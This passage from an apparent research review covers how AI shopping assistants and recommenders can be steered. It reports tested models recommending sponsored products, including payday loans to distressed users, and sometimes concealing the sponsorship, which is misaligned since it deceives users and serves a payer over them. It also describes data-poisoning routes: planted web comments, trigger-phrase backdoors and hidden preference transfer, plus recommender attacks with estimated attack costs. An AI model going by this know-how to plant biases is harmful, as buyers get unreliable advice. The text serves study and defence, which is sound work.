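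The user's apparent wealth also affected the recommendation. On average, the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users with well-paid occupations and 48.6% of those with poorly paid ones. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with exact figures for wealth and commission. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. The model's recommendations seem to have depended on whether the user could afford the more expensive flight, and hardly at all on what the company would earn from it.

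### How firm the sponsorship figures are

Maier and colleagues also repeated the main tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5 9B. The tendency is therefore not limited to the models Wu and colleagues chose.

The exact rates are less certain, because both teams used another language model as a judge to classify the answers. When Maier and colleagues had three judges classify the same 1,000 answers, the share classified as sponsored was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed even more about disclosure. GPT-4o classified 33% of all answers as hidden sponsorship, while an open-weight model classified only 5% that way. The finding that models often favour a sponsor is much better supported than any particular rate of concealment.

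Maier and colleagues tested recommendations of harmful products by searching the answers for specific text, so the result does not depend on a judge. The system prompt named payday lenders as sponsors, and the user described being in financial distress. A lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" appeared in all 200 trials with the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 with the others. This method also counts answers that warn against the loan, but the researchers checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that such errors made up less than 2%. In Wu and colleagues' version, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time.

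An operator cannot always get honest advice by adding an instruction to the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often. A similar instruction from Maier and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

Users had more success when Maier and colleagues added a short request to their prompts for a neutral comparison table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. The sponsored rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The table may not explain most of the drop, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight and no discussion of sponsorship reduced the open-weight rate to 2.4%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable option suits two comparable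 flights better than air purifiers, where the cheapest one may have the wrong filter and the buyer has to trust the assistant to say so.

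## Can a preference be trained into the model itself?

Training can influence an assistant without leaving any text in its input, unlike a saved memory or a system prompt. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token it predicts next. If the training text often claims that one company's purifiers are better than another's, the model comes to assign such claims a higher probability. That preference can then appear in any later conversation about purifiers.

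The purifier seller could try this in pretraining, by adding text to the open web, or in fine-tuning. Developers check fine-tuning examples more closely than pretraining text, but they sometimes get them from contractors or other outsiders.

### Rival companies in the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested the first route in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). (They are a different team from the Cornell researchers who attacked deep-research agents.) They trained five models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which they had planted.

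The planted text consisted of invented chats in which a user asked which of two things was better and the assistant always chose the target. Fifty of the comparisons were between rival companies or products, such as HP and Epson printers. Another 50 were factual, and the planted answer to these was always wrong. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison, trained the models on 40 and kept 10 for testing. An attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the target than to one favouring its rival.

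After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example requests with good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and often train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang's team did both with clean data, but the poisoned models still favoured the planted companies and the planted errors more often than unpoisoned models did. The bias needed no trigger, so it would affect anyone who asked about those companies.

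In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, but if the 100 comparisons shared it equally, each had only about 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues tested how small the planted share could be only for a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, not for preferences. That backdoor still worked after the later training when the planted share was 0.001%.

### Why 250 documents may not be enough

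Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the same kind of gibberish backdoor.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

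Such an experiment does not show that 250 favourable reviews can make a model recommend a purifier. Its trigger is a string that hardly occurs anywhere else, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. The names of real companies appear in many documents, with differing opinions. The model in the experiment also has to learn only one response, gibberish, whereas a preference has to carry over to questions about noise, price and filters that the planted text may not mention.

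The documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. A 40-word blog comment has perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500.

Later training can also weaken or remove planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, but they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after instruction tuning, even though it used 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

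### From a comment box to a training set

Planted text must also reach the training set. Earlier work concentrated on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route with far more pages, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text aimed at a random web page ends up in the training data:

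chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that survive filtering.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open training sets. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages.

For the second, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran a program that extracts the main text and discards menus and other clutter. The planted comment remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

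The third factor combines several filters from Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a filter for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. Together that is 5.5%, so

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment survives usually depends on the article above it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

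An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 planted documents into the training set. Most of these attempts would fail at once because they would be made on random pages that have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts.

Posting may be harder than the first factor implies. In a larger count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. The researchers posted only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones, so the estimate does not account for moderators or spam filters. Commercial developers may also collect and filter pages differently.

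Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes. To reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, and most of the text on each page would still be other people's. If the average page had 1,000 tokens, 50-token comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.007% of the training text.

### What rewriting removes, and why advertisements fail

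Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately by having GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages, and the trigger for a harmful-request backdoor in 6.7%. But the claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

A preference is harder to remove by rewriting than a simple backdoor, because it depends on the meaning of the text rather than an exact string. If the other steps stayed the same, rewriting would raise the number of attempts needed for 250 documents from about 190,000 to 290,000.

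Automatically placed advertisements, which anyone can pay to run on thousands of sites, failed as an alternative because of how Common Crawl saves pages. It saves each page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that fills the advertisement slots, so the slots are usually empty. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million slots on about 331,000 saved pages.

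They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the code. Most ad slots filled, but 76% of all slots held a separate embedded document, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. About 6% had readable text, none of it from advertisers, only Google's topic suggestions and stray pieces of code.

The test left out sponsored articles and other promotions that a site's owner places in the page. A sponsored review of the purifier is part of the page's own text, so the technical barrier that stops automatic advertisements would not stop it. Sponsored reviews are harder to place at scale because each publisher has to agree.

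### How much of the preference survived

Graf and colleagues next tested whether text of this kind changes a model. They used three pairs of companies from the earlier experiments: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the first company. They planted 40 of these in the training text and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of five sizes, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and then instruction-tuned them on clean examples.

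The test compared the probabilities of two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
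|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the preference was clear in models of every size. At the highest rate of planted text, it hardly depended on model size. At the lowest rate, it grew with size, but the larger models were also trained on more planted text, because training text was scaled to model size at about 40 tokens per parameter.

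In a rough comparison, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share before tuning, as in the gibberish experiments. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on about 270,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much other text. At about 2.7 million planted tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

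Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and generally removed more in larger models. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%, though the 709-million-parameter model kept only about 4%. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are 0.9 to 3.3 points and could be partly noise, since they are based on 20 test questions per pair of companies. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift was larger with 0.01% planted text than with 0.1%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

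The form of the planted text also mattered. The table covers text laid out as a chat, with user and assistant labels that a filter could easily catch. The version without labels looked more like a real comment and would be easiest to hide. Before tuning, it worked about as well as the chat version, with shifts of 17 to 20 points. After tuning, it had no visible effect in the two largest models, with shifts of +0.1 points at 709 million parameters and −0.3 at 1.3 billion.

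The experiment also required far more text than 250 comments. For the largest model, even the 0.001% rate means about 520,000 planted tokens, or about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At HalfLife's rate of inclusion, an attacker would need about 8 million attempts on random pages to plant that many comments, for a shift of 2.3 points after tuning. The estimate of 190,000 attempts applies to a simple backdoor, not to planting a preference.

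### Fixes when developers prepare the data

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers turn web pages into training text. They did not test them.

- Extraction programs could treat comments differently from the article, either removing them or applying stricter filters to them.
- Filters could give less weight to pages on which anyone can post without an account.
- Developers could compare copies of the same page from different dates and flag those where new user-written text has appeared.

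Removing comments would be the simplest change and would close this route almost completely wherever the program recognises comments. But it would also remove honest discussion, such as buyers reporting that a purifier broke after a month. The third change would flag many harmless pages, because active comment sections always gain new text. None of the three changes would catch promotional articles in the main body of a page, such as those GEO vendors publish in bulk.

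Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. Developers of popular platforms could have a large effect by making their default settings stricter. WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its defaults would reach much of the web that allows comments.

### A restaurant chain behind the words "fast food"

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more influence per example than pretraining does, because the datasets are smaller and the training comes later. The attacker can also use a backdoor to tie the preference to a topic. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as a fixed word, from meta-triggers, which depend on meaning or style. An ordinary phrase is a convenient trigger because users type it themselves, without the attacker having to insert anything later.

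According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that about 100 planted training examples could make a model called T5 treat chosen phrases as negative. Two other attack methods followed, AutoPoison in 2023 and virtual prompt injection in 2024. Virtual prompt injection changed a model's answers only on chosen topics, as if its prompt contained an extra instruction.

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated the process by having a language model choose a natural trigger phrase, write the planted examples and revise any that seemed awkward. One complete attack took about 21 minutes and cost well under a dollar in computing.

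In their recommendation test, the trigger was "fast food" and the target was McDonald's. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 clean examples mixed with 10, 50, 100 or 200 planted ones. They then gave each model 50 new prompts containing the trigger and counted how often it named McDonald's in a sensible context.

| Model | 10 planted examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
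| Mistral 7B | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.1% | not reported | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | not reported | not reported | 99.9% |

For the two OpenAI models, the researchers uploaded the planted examples to the company's fine-tuning service, which did not require access to the models' parameters. For the three open models, scores on ordinary questions barely changed as the number of planted examples rose, so a developer who checked only general quality would probably not notice the attack.

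The success rates lack an unpoisoned control for comparison. McDonald's is so well known that a clean model would probably name it in many answers about fast food. If training on 10 examples did not make the models name it less often, the rates with 10 examples are a rough upper limit on how often clean models would name it. On that basis, 200 examples raised the mention rate by at least 64 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Llama. An unknown purifier brand would be a harder and more informative test of the attack, since a clean model would almost never mention it.

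The missing control also makes the results for defences hard to interpret. Li and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from the Llama model whose training data included 200 planted examples. More fine-tuning on clean data lowered the rate from 96.3% to 73.5%, and pruning, which deletes less important parameters, lowered it to 71.4%. Two other methods left it at 75.5% and 89.8%. If a clean model would name McDonald's in half of its answers, much of the remaining rate would not be due to the attack.

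Two features of the setup probably favoured the attacker. The 200 planted examples made up one in six training examples, a larger share than a supplier could easily hide in a big dataset. Every test prompt also contained the exact trigger, so it is unclear whether a request without it, such as one for a quick burger, would have the same effect.

### A preference hidden in harmless examples

The planted examples in the fast-food test name the target, so a developer could search for a brand that appears suspiciously often. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a preference using examples that don't name the target. They told one model to love an entity, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the entity or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining answers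 looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

Other models fine-tuned on this data, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference. When asked for their favourite in the relevant category, they often named the entity, while models trained on clean data almost never did. After fine-tuning on one dataset of 20,000 examples, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96% of answers, but Gemma 4 12B in only 6%.

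Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that filter or alter the training data, and none of them reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model judged the data after being given a full description of the attack. In another, a model reworded every answer. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the preference. Inspecting a fine-tuning dataset is therefore not a substitute for knowing who produced it.

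The attack has limits. The researchers used fully poisoned datasets except when testing smaller shares, and success depended on the percentage of planted examples. A set with 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean. In fine-tuning experiments with an ordinary backdoor, Souly's team had found that success depended on the number of planted examples, not the percentage. A subtle preference may therefore be easier to dilute with clean data than a trigger with a fixed response. The attack's targets were countries, politicians and religions, so the results do not show whether the method would work for a small purifier brand.

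### From small models to commercial ones

The evidence on fine-tuning already includes commercial models, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer current. The main uncertainty is whether an attacker can get examples into somebody's fine-tuning data. A retailer that fine-tunes a model for its shopping assistant on downloaded or purchased data is a more likely victim than the developer of a general assistant. The damage would then be limited to that retailer's customers.

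The evidence on pretraining conflicts. Graf and colleagues found that the preference faded as model size increased. This would be reassuring if the trend continued, since commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters. But Zhang's team found that preferences between companies survived tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. The two studies differed in their training text, the amount of it and their tuning examples, so the preference in the first study may have faded for reasons other than size.

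An attack with a fixed response showed the opposite trend. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an agent run a particular command on a computer. The backdoor survived all later training and grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also found that larger models were more sensitive, but they measured a different kind of harm, the loss of general quality caused by corrupted text.

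One possible explanation is that clean tuning examples rarely involve a fixed command linked to a particular trigger, so they do not correct it. They do teach a model to compare options and give balanced answers, which could overwrite a crude preference for one company. Nobody has tested this directly, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether behaviour more complex than a memorised string would be as persistent.

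They also found that documents stating the planted rule as a fact worked better than sample dialogues. Zhang's and Graf's teams both used questions followed by answers, even in the version without labels. Plain statements about a company might leave a more lasting preference, so the small shifts in tuned models may not be an upper limit.

The tests are also quite different from a real shopping question. A shift of two or three points in a forced choice between Boeing and Airbus does not show how often a model would put an unknown purifier in its top three. An assistant that searches the web also draws on current pages, which might outweigh or reinforce a weak preference from training.

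On present evidence, the purifier seller would do better to plant a slanted web page than to plant comments in pretraining data. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a single slanted page in the input usually put an unsuitable product in the top three. In Graf's largest model, thousands of planted comments shifted a choice between two options by a few points after tuning. The seller would also have to wait for the next model and could not be sure that its developer had used the comments. Pretraining might still suit a patient attacker who wants to shift opinion on a broad subject, because of its reach and persistence.

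Only companies that train large models can measure the risk at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end of training. Planting a preference between two invented purifier brands in the same way would test this risk directly.

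## How are the recommenders inside shops and streaming services attacked?

A shop's recommender learns from what customers click, buy and review, so anyone with an account can add to its training data. It uses a customer's history, and often the items' descriptions, to rank products from a fixed catalogue, without the customer having to ask a question. A streaming service does the same with films or videos. A chatbot, by contrast, can name any product mentioned in text it has processed.

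Older recommenders learn only which items the same people choose, without using information about the items themselves. Newer ones use a language model in one of three ways. The model may read the user's history as text and name the next item, or it may turn descriptions and pictures into lists of numbers that the recommender compares. It may also simulate users and products as agents that keep notes in ordinary language.

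Researchers usually measure an attack by the top-20 or top-10 rate, the share of ordinary users whose first 20 or 10 recommendations include the target. They tend to choose unpopular targets, whose rate starts at or near zero. All the experiments below used public research datasets, mostly Amazon reviews, or simulations rather than live shops, and they do not count the cost of making fake purchases in a live shop.

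### Fake customers

The oldest attack is shilling, in which the attacker opens fake accounts and uses them to rate or buy the target item. The purifier seller, for example, might use fake accounts to buy a best-selling humidifier and then the purifier. If enough accounts do this, the recommender links the two products and shows the purifier to people who bought the humidifier. Buying only the purifier works less well because it doesn't link the purifier to anything other customers buy.

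### Recommenders that spell out a code

A generative recommender writes its recommendation as a code instead of scoring every item. A separate program first gives each item a short code based on its description. In one catalogue of industrial supplies, the codes for two measuring tools, a digital angle gauge (104-196-253) and a digital caliper (104-186-66), both begin with 104. The model reads the codes in a user's history and predicts the next item's code, one number at a time.

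The first number carries the most meaning. *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.740 between items that share only the first number (1 would be a perfect match). Items that share every number except the first average 0.582, barely above the 0.570 for items in general. A wrong first number also sends the model to the wrong part of the catalogue, and according to *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the later numbers are unlikely to correct the error.

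In principle, then, a seller could reword a description until the product's code starts with the same number as the codes of popular products. In *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026), alternative descriptions of the same items changed 38.4% of the exact codes. But that figure counts changes anywhere in the code, not just in the first number, and a seller would also have to produce a change that helps the product.

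*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses invented histories and leaves the codes unchanged. The attacker can see the catalogue and query the recommender, but cannot see real users' histories, the model or the program that assigns the codes. The attacker picks a popular item as the trigger. Each fake history contains one or two lead-in items, then the trigger, then the target. After retraining, the model should recommend the target to real users whose latest item is the trigger.

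The researchers used two Amazon datasets and one short-video dataset, and made 0.5% or 1% of the training histories fake. They tested the clean and poisoned models on the same histories, all ending in the trigger. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the top-10 rate.

| Content of the fake histories | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | Videos, 0.5% | Videos, 1% |
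|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, target | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random items, trigger, target | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Chosen items, trigger, target | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

In the two Amazon datasets, the trigger accounted for most of the attack's effect. The lead-in items were chosen because the recommender often shows them and already ranks the trigger highly after them. They helped most when there were few fake histories, but made almost no difference for office products at 1% fake histories. In one industrial test history that ended with the caliper, the target, a metal clamp, was absent from the clean model's 50 saved recommendations but ranked first in the poisoned model's.

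These gains apply only to users who have just chosen the trigger, so the attack reaches fewer people than readers might infer from the percentages, but it is also harder to notice. When histories did not end in a trigger, recommendation quality stayed stable for the Amazon datasets and dropped slightly for videos. Zhang and colleagues tested recommenders that ran on small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They did not test a deployed service, although large short-video platforms already use generative recommenders.

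### Rewritten titles and a hidden prompt

Some recommenders put the user's history into a prompt as a list of titles and ask a language model for the next item. A seller controls the title of a product but cannot see the prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, tested whether that secrecy protects the shop. Their attack has three steps:

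1. The attacker guesses the prompt. A language model proposes instructions that could explain the purchases visible to the public. The attacker scores them, combines and varies the best ones, and repeats until the score stops improving.
2. The attacker trains a smaller copy of the recommender on 20% of the real purchase data, plus answers from a limited number of queries to the real system.
3. The attacker rewrites the target's title to resemble the titles of items that are often recommended, and uses the copy to build plausible fake histories.

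The attack targeted five of the least popular items in each dataset and used fake accounts equal in number to 2% of all users. In one example, an eyebrow pencil's new title added the pencil's weight and the claim that it was long-wearing.

| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts | Top-10 rate, before → after | Top-50 rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 40,226 | about 800 | 0.0105% → 0.0405% | 0.0317% → 0.0927% |
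| Goodreads books | 6,031 | about 120 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.0657% |
| Steam games | 29,876 | about 600 | 0% → 0.0105% | 0.0843% → 0.1635% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these recommenders are "highly vulnerable". The top-10 rate for beauty products nearly quadrupled, but if the rates are shares of users, about 800 fake accounts put a target in the top ten for roughly 12 more people. On Goodreads, adding stray punctuation to the titles, with no fake accounts, raised the top-50 rate as much as the full attack did.

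So a hidden prompt does not stop an attacker from building a useful copy of the system. Copies trained with the guessed prompt matched the real recommender's lists better than copies whose prompts were found by two other methods. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that such an attacker can do serious damage, at least for very unpopular items.

### Pictures and text altered together

Many recommenders use product photos as well as text. If a seller changes only one of them, the other still ties the product to its original meaning. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed both so that they agreed.

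Their attack starts from public best-seller lists. It averages the representations of popular items in the target's category, then edits the target to reduce this number:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the target and the best-seller average.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program finds the words and parts of the picture that most affect the combined representation. It edits the picture, then the text, and repeats. Accounts the attacker controls then add the altered item to their histories.

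The attacker does not have the recommender's parameters but knows which public text and image models it builds on. Guan and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of users, or about 39 of the 39,387 in the clothing dataset. The target's top-20 rate rose from zero to 71.7% for clothing, 58.4% for sports goods and 86.7% for toys. In a dataset of short videos, the top-10 rate reached 80.7%. The target seldom reached the top five in two of the Amazon categories, with rates of 11.6% for clothing and 8.5% for sports goods, but its rate for toys was 40.7%.

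The researchers added the parts of the attack one at a time on the clothing data. Histories that paired the unaltered target with popular items gave a top-20 rate of 26.7%. Editing the target's picture raised the rate to 41.7%, and also editing the text, but independently of the picture, raised it to 56.2%. Coordinating the two edits raised it to 71.7%, so coordination accounted for only about a fifth of the final rate.

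The attack weakened when it had several targets. The average top-20 rate for clothing was 29.0% with three targets and 13.0% with five. The picture edits changed numerical features that an image model had extracted in advance, so a real seller would have to produce a photo with those features, which may be harder.

### Products that remember their buyers

In some experimental recommenders, a language model acts as an agent for every user and every product. After each purchase, the model compares the user agent's choice with what the real person did, then rewrites both agents' notes. A purifier's notes might come to say that people with allergies like it. The next user's agent reads those notes and may copy the idea into its own notes.

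In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this process to promote a product. The seller edits the product's description to include the qualities that make popular products appealing, such as comfort or durability. A few fake accounts then move step by step from popular items to the target, so buying it looks like a natural development of their tastes. The seller writes no fake reviews and cannot see the model or anyone's notes.

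The experiments used 100 users sampled from each of several Amazon datasets. The attack added fake accounts equal to 5% of those users, each with at most six interactions. Across three recommenders and two of the datasets (music and films), the target then appeared in the top 20 an average of 38.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the best competing attack in each setting.

The recommenders ranked only 100 candidates for each user, so a random order would put any one of them in the top 20 for 20% of users. The attack put its target there for nearly 40%. Without the attack, an unpopular item would probably reach the top 20 for far fewer than 20% of users. Attacks that used only fake histories rarely got the target into the top ten for more than 3% of users, whereas a random order would do so for 10%.

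In a separate experiment on how ideas spread, Hao and colleagues put four rare phrases into the notes of one artificial user, let that user take part in one round and then removed it. By the fifth round, 38% of the 100 real users had picked up at least one of the phrases, compared with about 2% in a control without the artificial user. Among users who shared an item with the artificial user, 33.6% adopted the planted claim, compared with 25.8% of users one step further away and 6.7% of the rest.

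A planted memory in a personal assistant affects one user, but here it spreads to others through the products' notes. The experiment does not show that a seller's text would spread as far, because the researchers wrote the phrases directly into an agent's notes, which the attacker in their scenario cannot do. The experiment also had only 100 users, so any two were more closely connected than they would be in a large shop.

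### A feed that follows an agent's likes

The user of a recommender may also be an AI agent, such as one that manages a person's social media account. In Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, the attacker plants posts and waits for the agent's own likes to bring more of them into its feed. The tests used a simulated social network that scores each post as

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts).

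Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted one has 0.70. With no likes yet, the ordinary post ranks higher. If the agent then likes several posts that resemble the planted one, the planted post's average similarity to liked posts might be 0.95, against 0.65 for the ordinary post. The planted post then ranks higher, with a score of 1.37 against 1.32.

The attacker therefore writes a chain of posts that starts close to the user's interests and gradually moves away. A purifier seller targeting someone with asthma might begin with general posts about asthma and end with praise for the purifier. The attacker has to know the user's public profile, but adds all the posts at once and doesn't adjust them later.

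Xing and colleagues mixed 200 planted posts, divided into five stages, with 2,000 ordinary ones. They ran 50 simulated users for 400 rounds with each of six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Posts from the last stage took an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model, to fill half of the ten-post feed. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates for the feed only because of the likes, as they were otherwise too unlike the profile to qualify.

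The planted posts could shift an agent's feed even when the agent did not prefer them. DeepSeek liked 12 to 13% of them, about the same as its rate for ordinary posts, and its feed still shifted. A test with OpenClaw, an agent that people use to act for them online, also ended with many planted posts in the feed.

The gradual chain may matter less than its design suggests. When the researchers used only last-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users still saw some of them, compared with all 50 when they used more stages. The simulation also removed each post once the agent liked it. An agent that liked one post in ten would use up about 400 of the 2,200 posts over 400 rounds, leaving less competition for the planted ones. Real feeds keep receiving new posts and take account of popularity and date, which the experiment left out.

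### What carried over from fake ratings

The four attacks on shop and video recommenders still need fake or compromised accounts, and all link the target to popular items, as shilling did. The main change is that an item's own text and pictures now affect its rank. Guan and colleagues compared old and new methods on the same recommenders, with the attacker controlling the same share of accounts. The table gives top-20 rates, which were zero without an attack.

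| Attack | Clothing | Sports | Toys | Clothing, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake histories with only the target | 2.2% | 7.5% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Target at random places in histories | 13.3% | 11.9% | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Popular items and the target | 4.3% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Best text-only edit | 5.7% | 7.8% | 12.2% | 28.6% |
| Best picture-only edit | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% | 26.1% |
| Coordinated text, picture and histories | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% | 48.5% |

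Guan and colleagues argue that recommenders that combine text and pictures naturally resist the older attacks, but their results include a large exception. For toys with the larger model, an older attack that places the target at random in fake histories gave a top-20 rate of 95.4%, close to the coordinated attack's 96.5%. The coordinated attack also reached 63 to 90% on a recommender not built on a language model, so part of the weakness comes from combining text and pictures rather than from language models.

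Removing a fake account may also achieve less than it used to. A shop can delete a fake rating and retrain an older recommender without it. But in the experiment with planted phrases, the claim kept spreading after the artificial user had gone, because other agents had already rewritten it into their own notes.

Detectors designed for shilling look for accounts that behave unusually, and they did poorly against the new attacks. When Zhang and colleagues set one to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0 and 1.2% of their fake ones, hardly better than picking accounts at random. A filter that checks users' histories left the coordinated attack on clothing at 71.7%, and removing rare words from the item's text lowered it only to 68.2%.

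## Does poisoned advice change what people and buying agents choose?

A poisoned recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it. For the purifier seller to profit, the person with asthma has to follow the advice, or a software agent has to place the order. If nobody would buy the target otherwise, then

share of users who buy the target = mention rate × share who buy after a mention.

The web experiments measured the mention rate. The evidence on the second factor comes from studies of steering by the assistant's operator rather than by a planted page.

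### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cited earlier for the models' wording, also measured what people chose. In early 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so a reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

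The last column gives the average share of correct answers when readers named the books they thought the system had favoured. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
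| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
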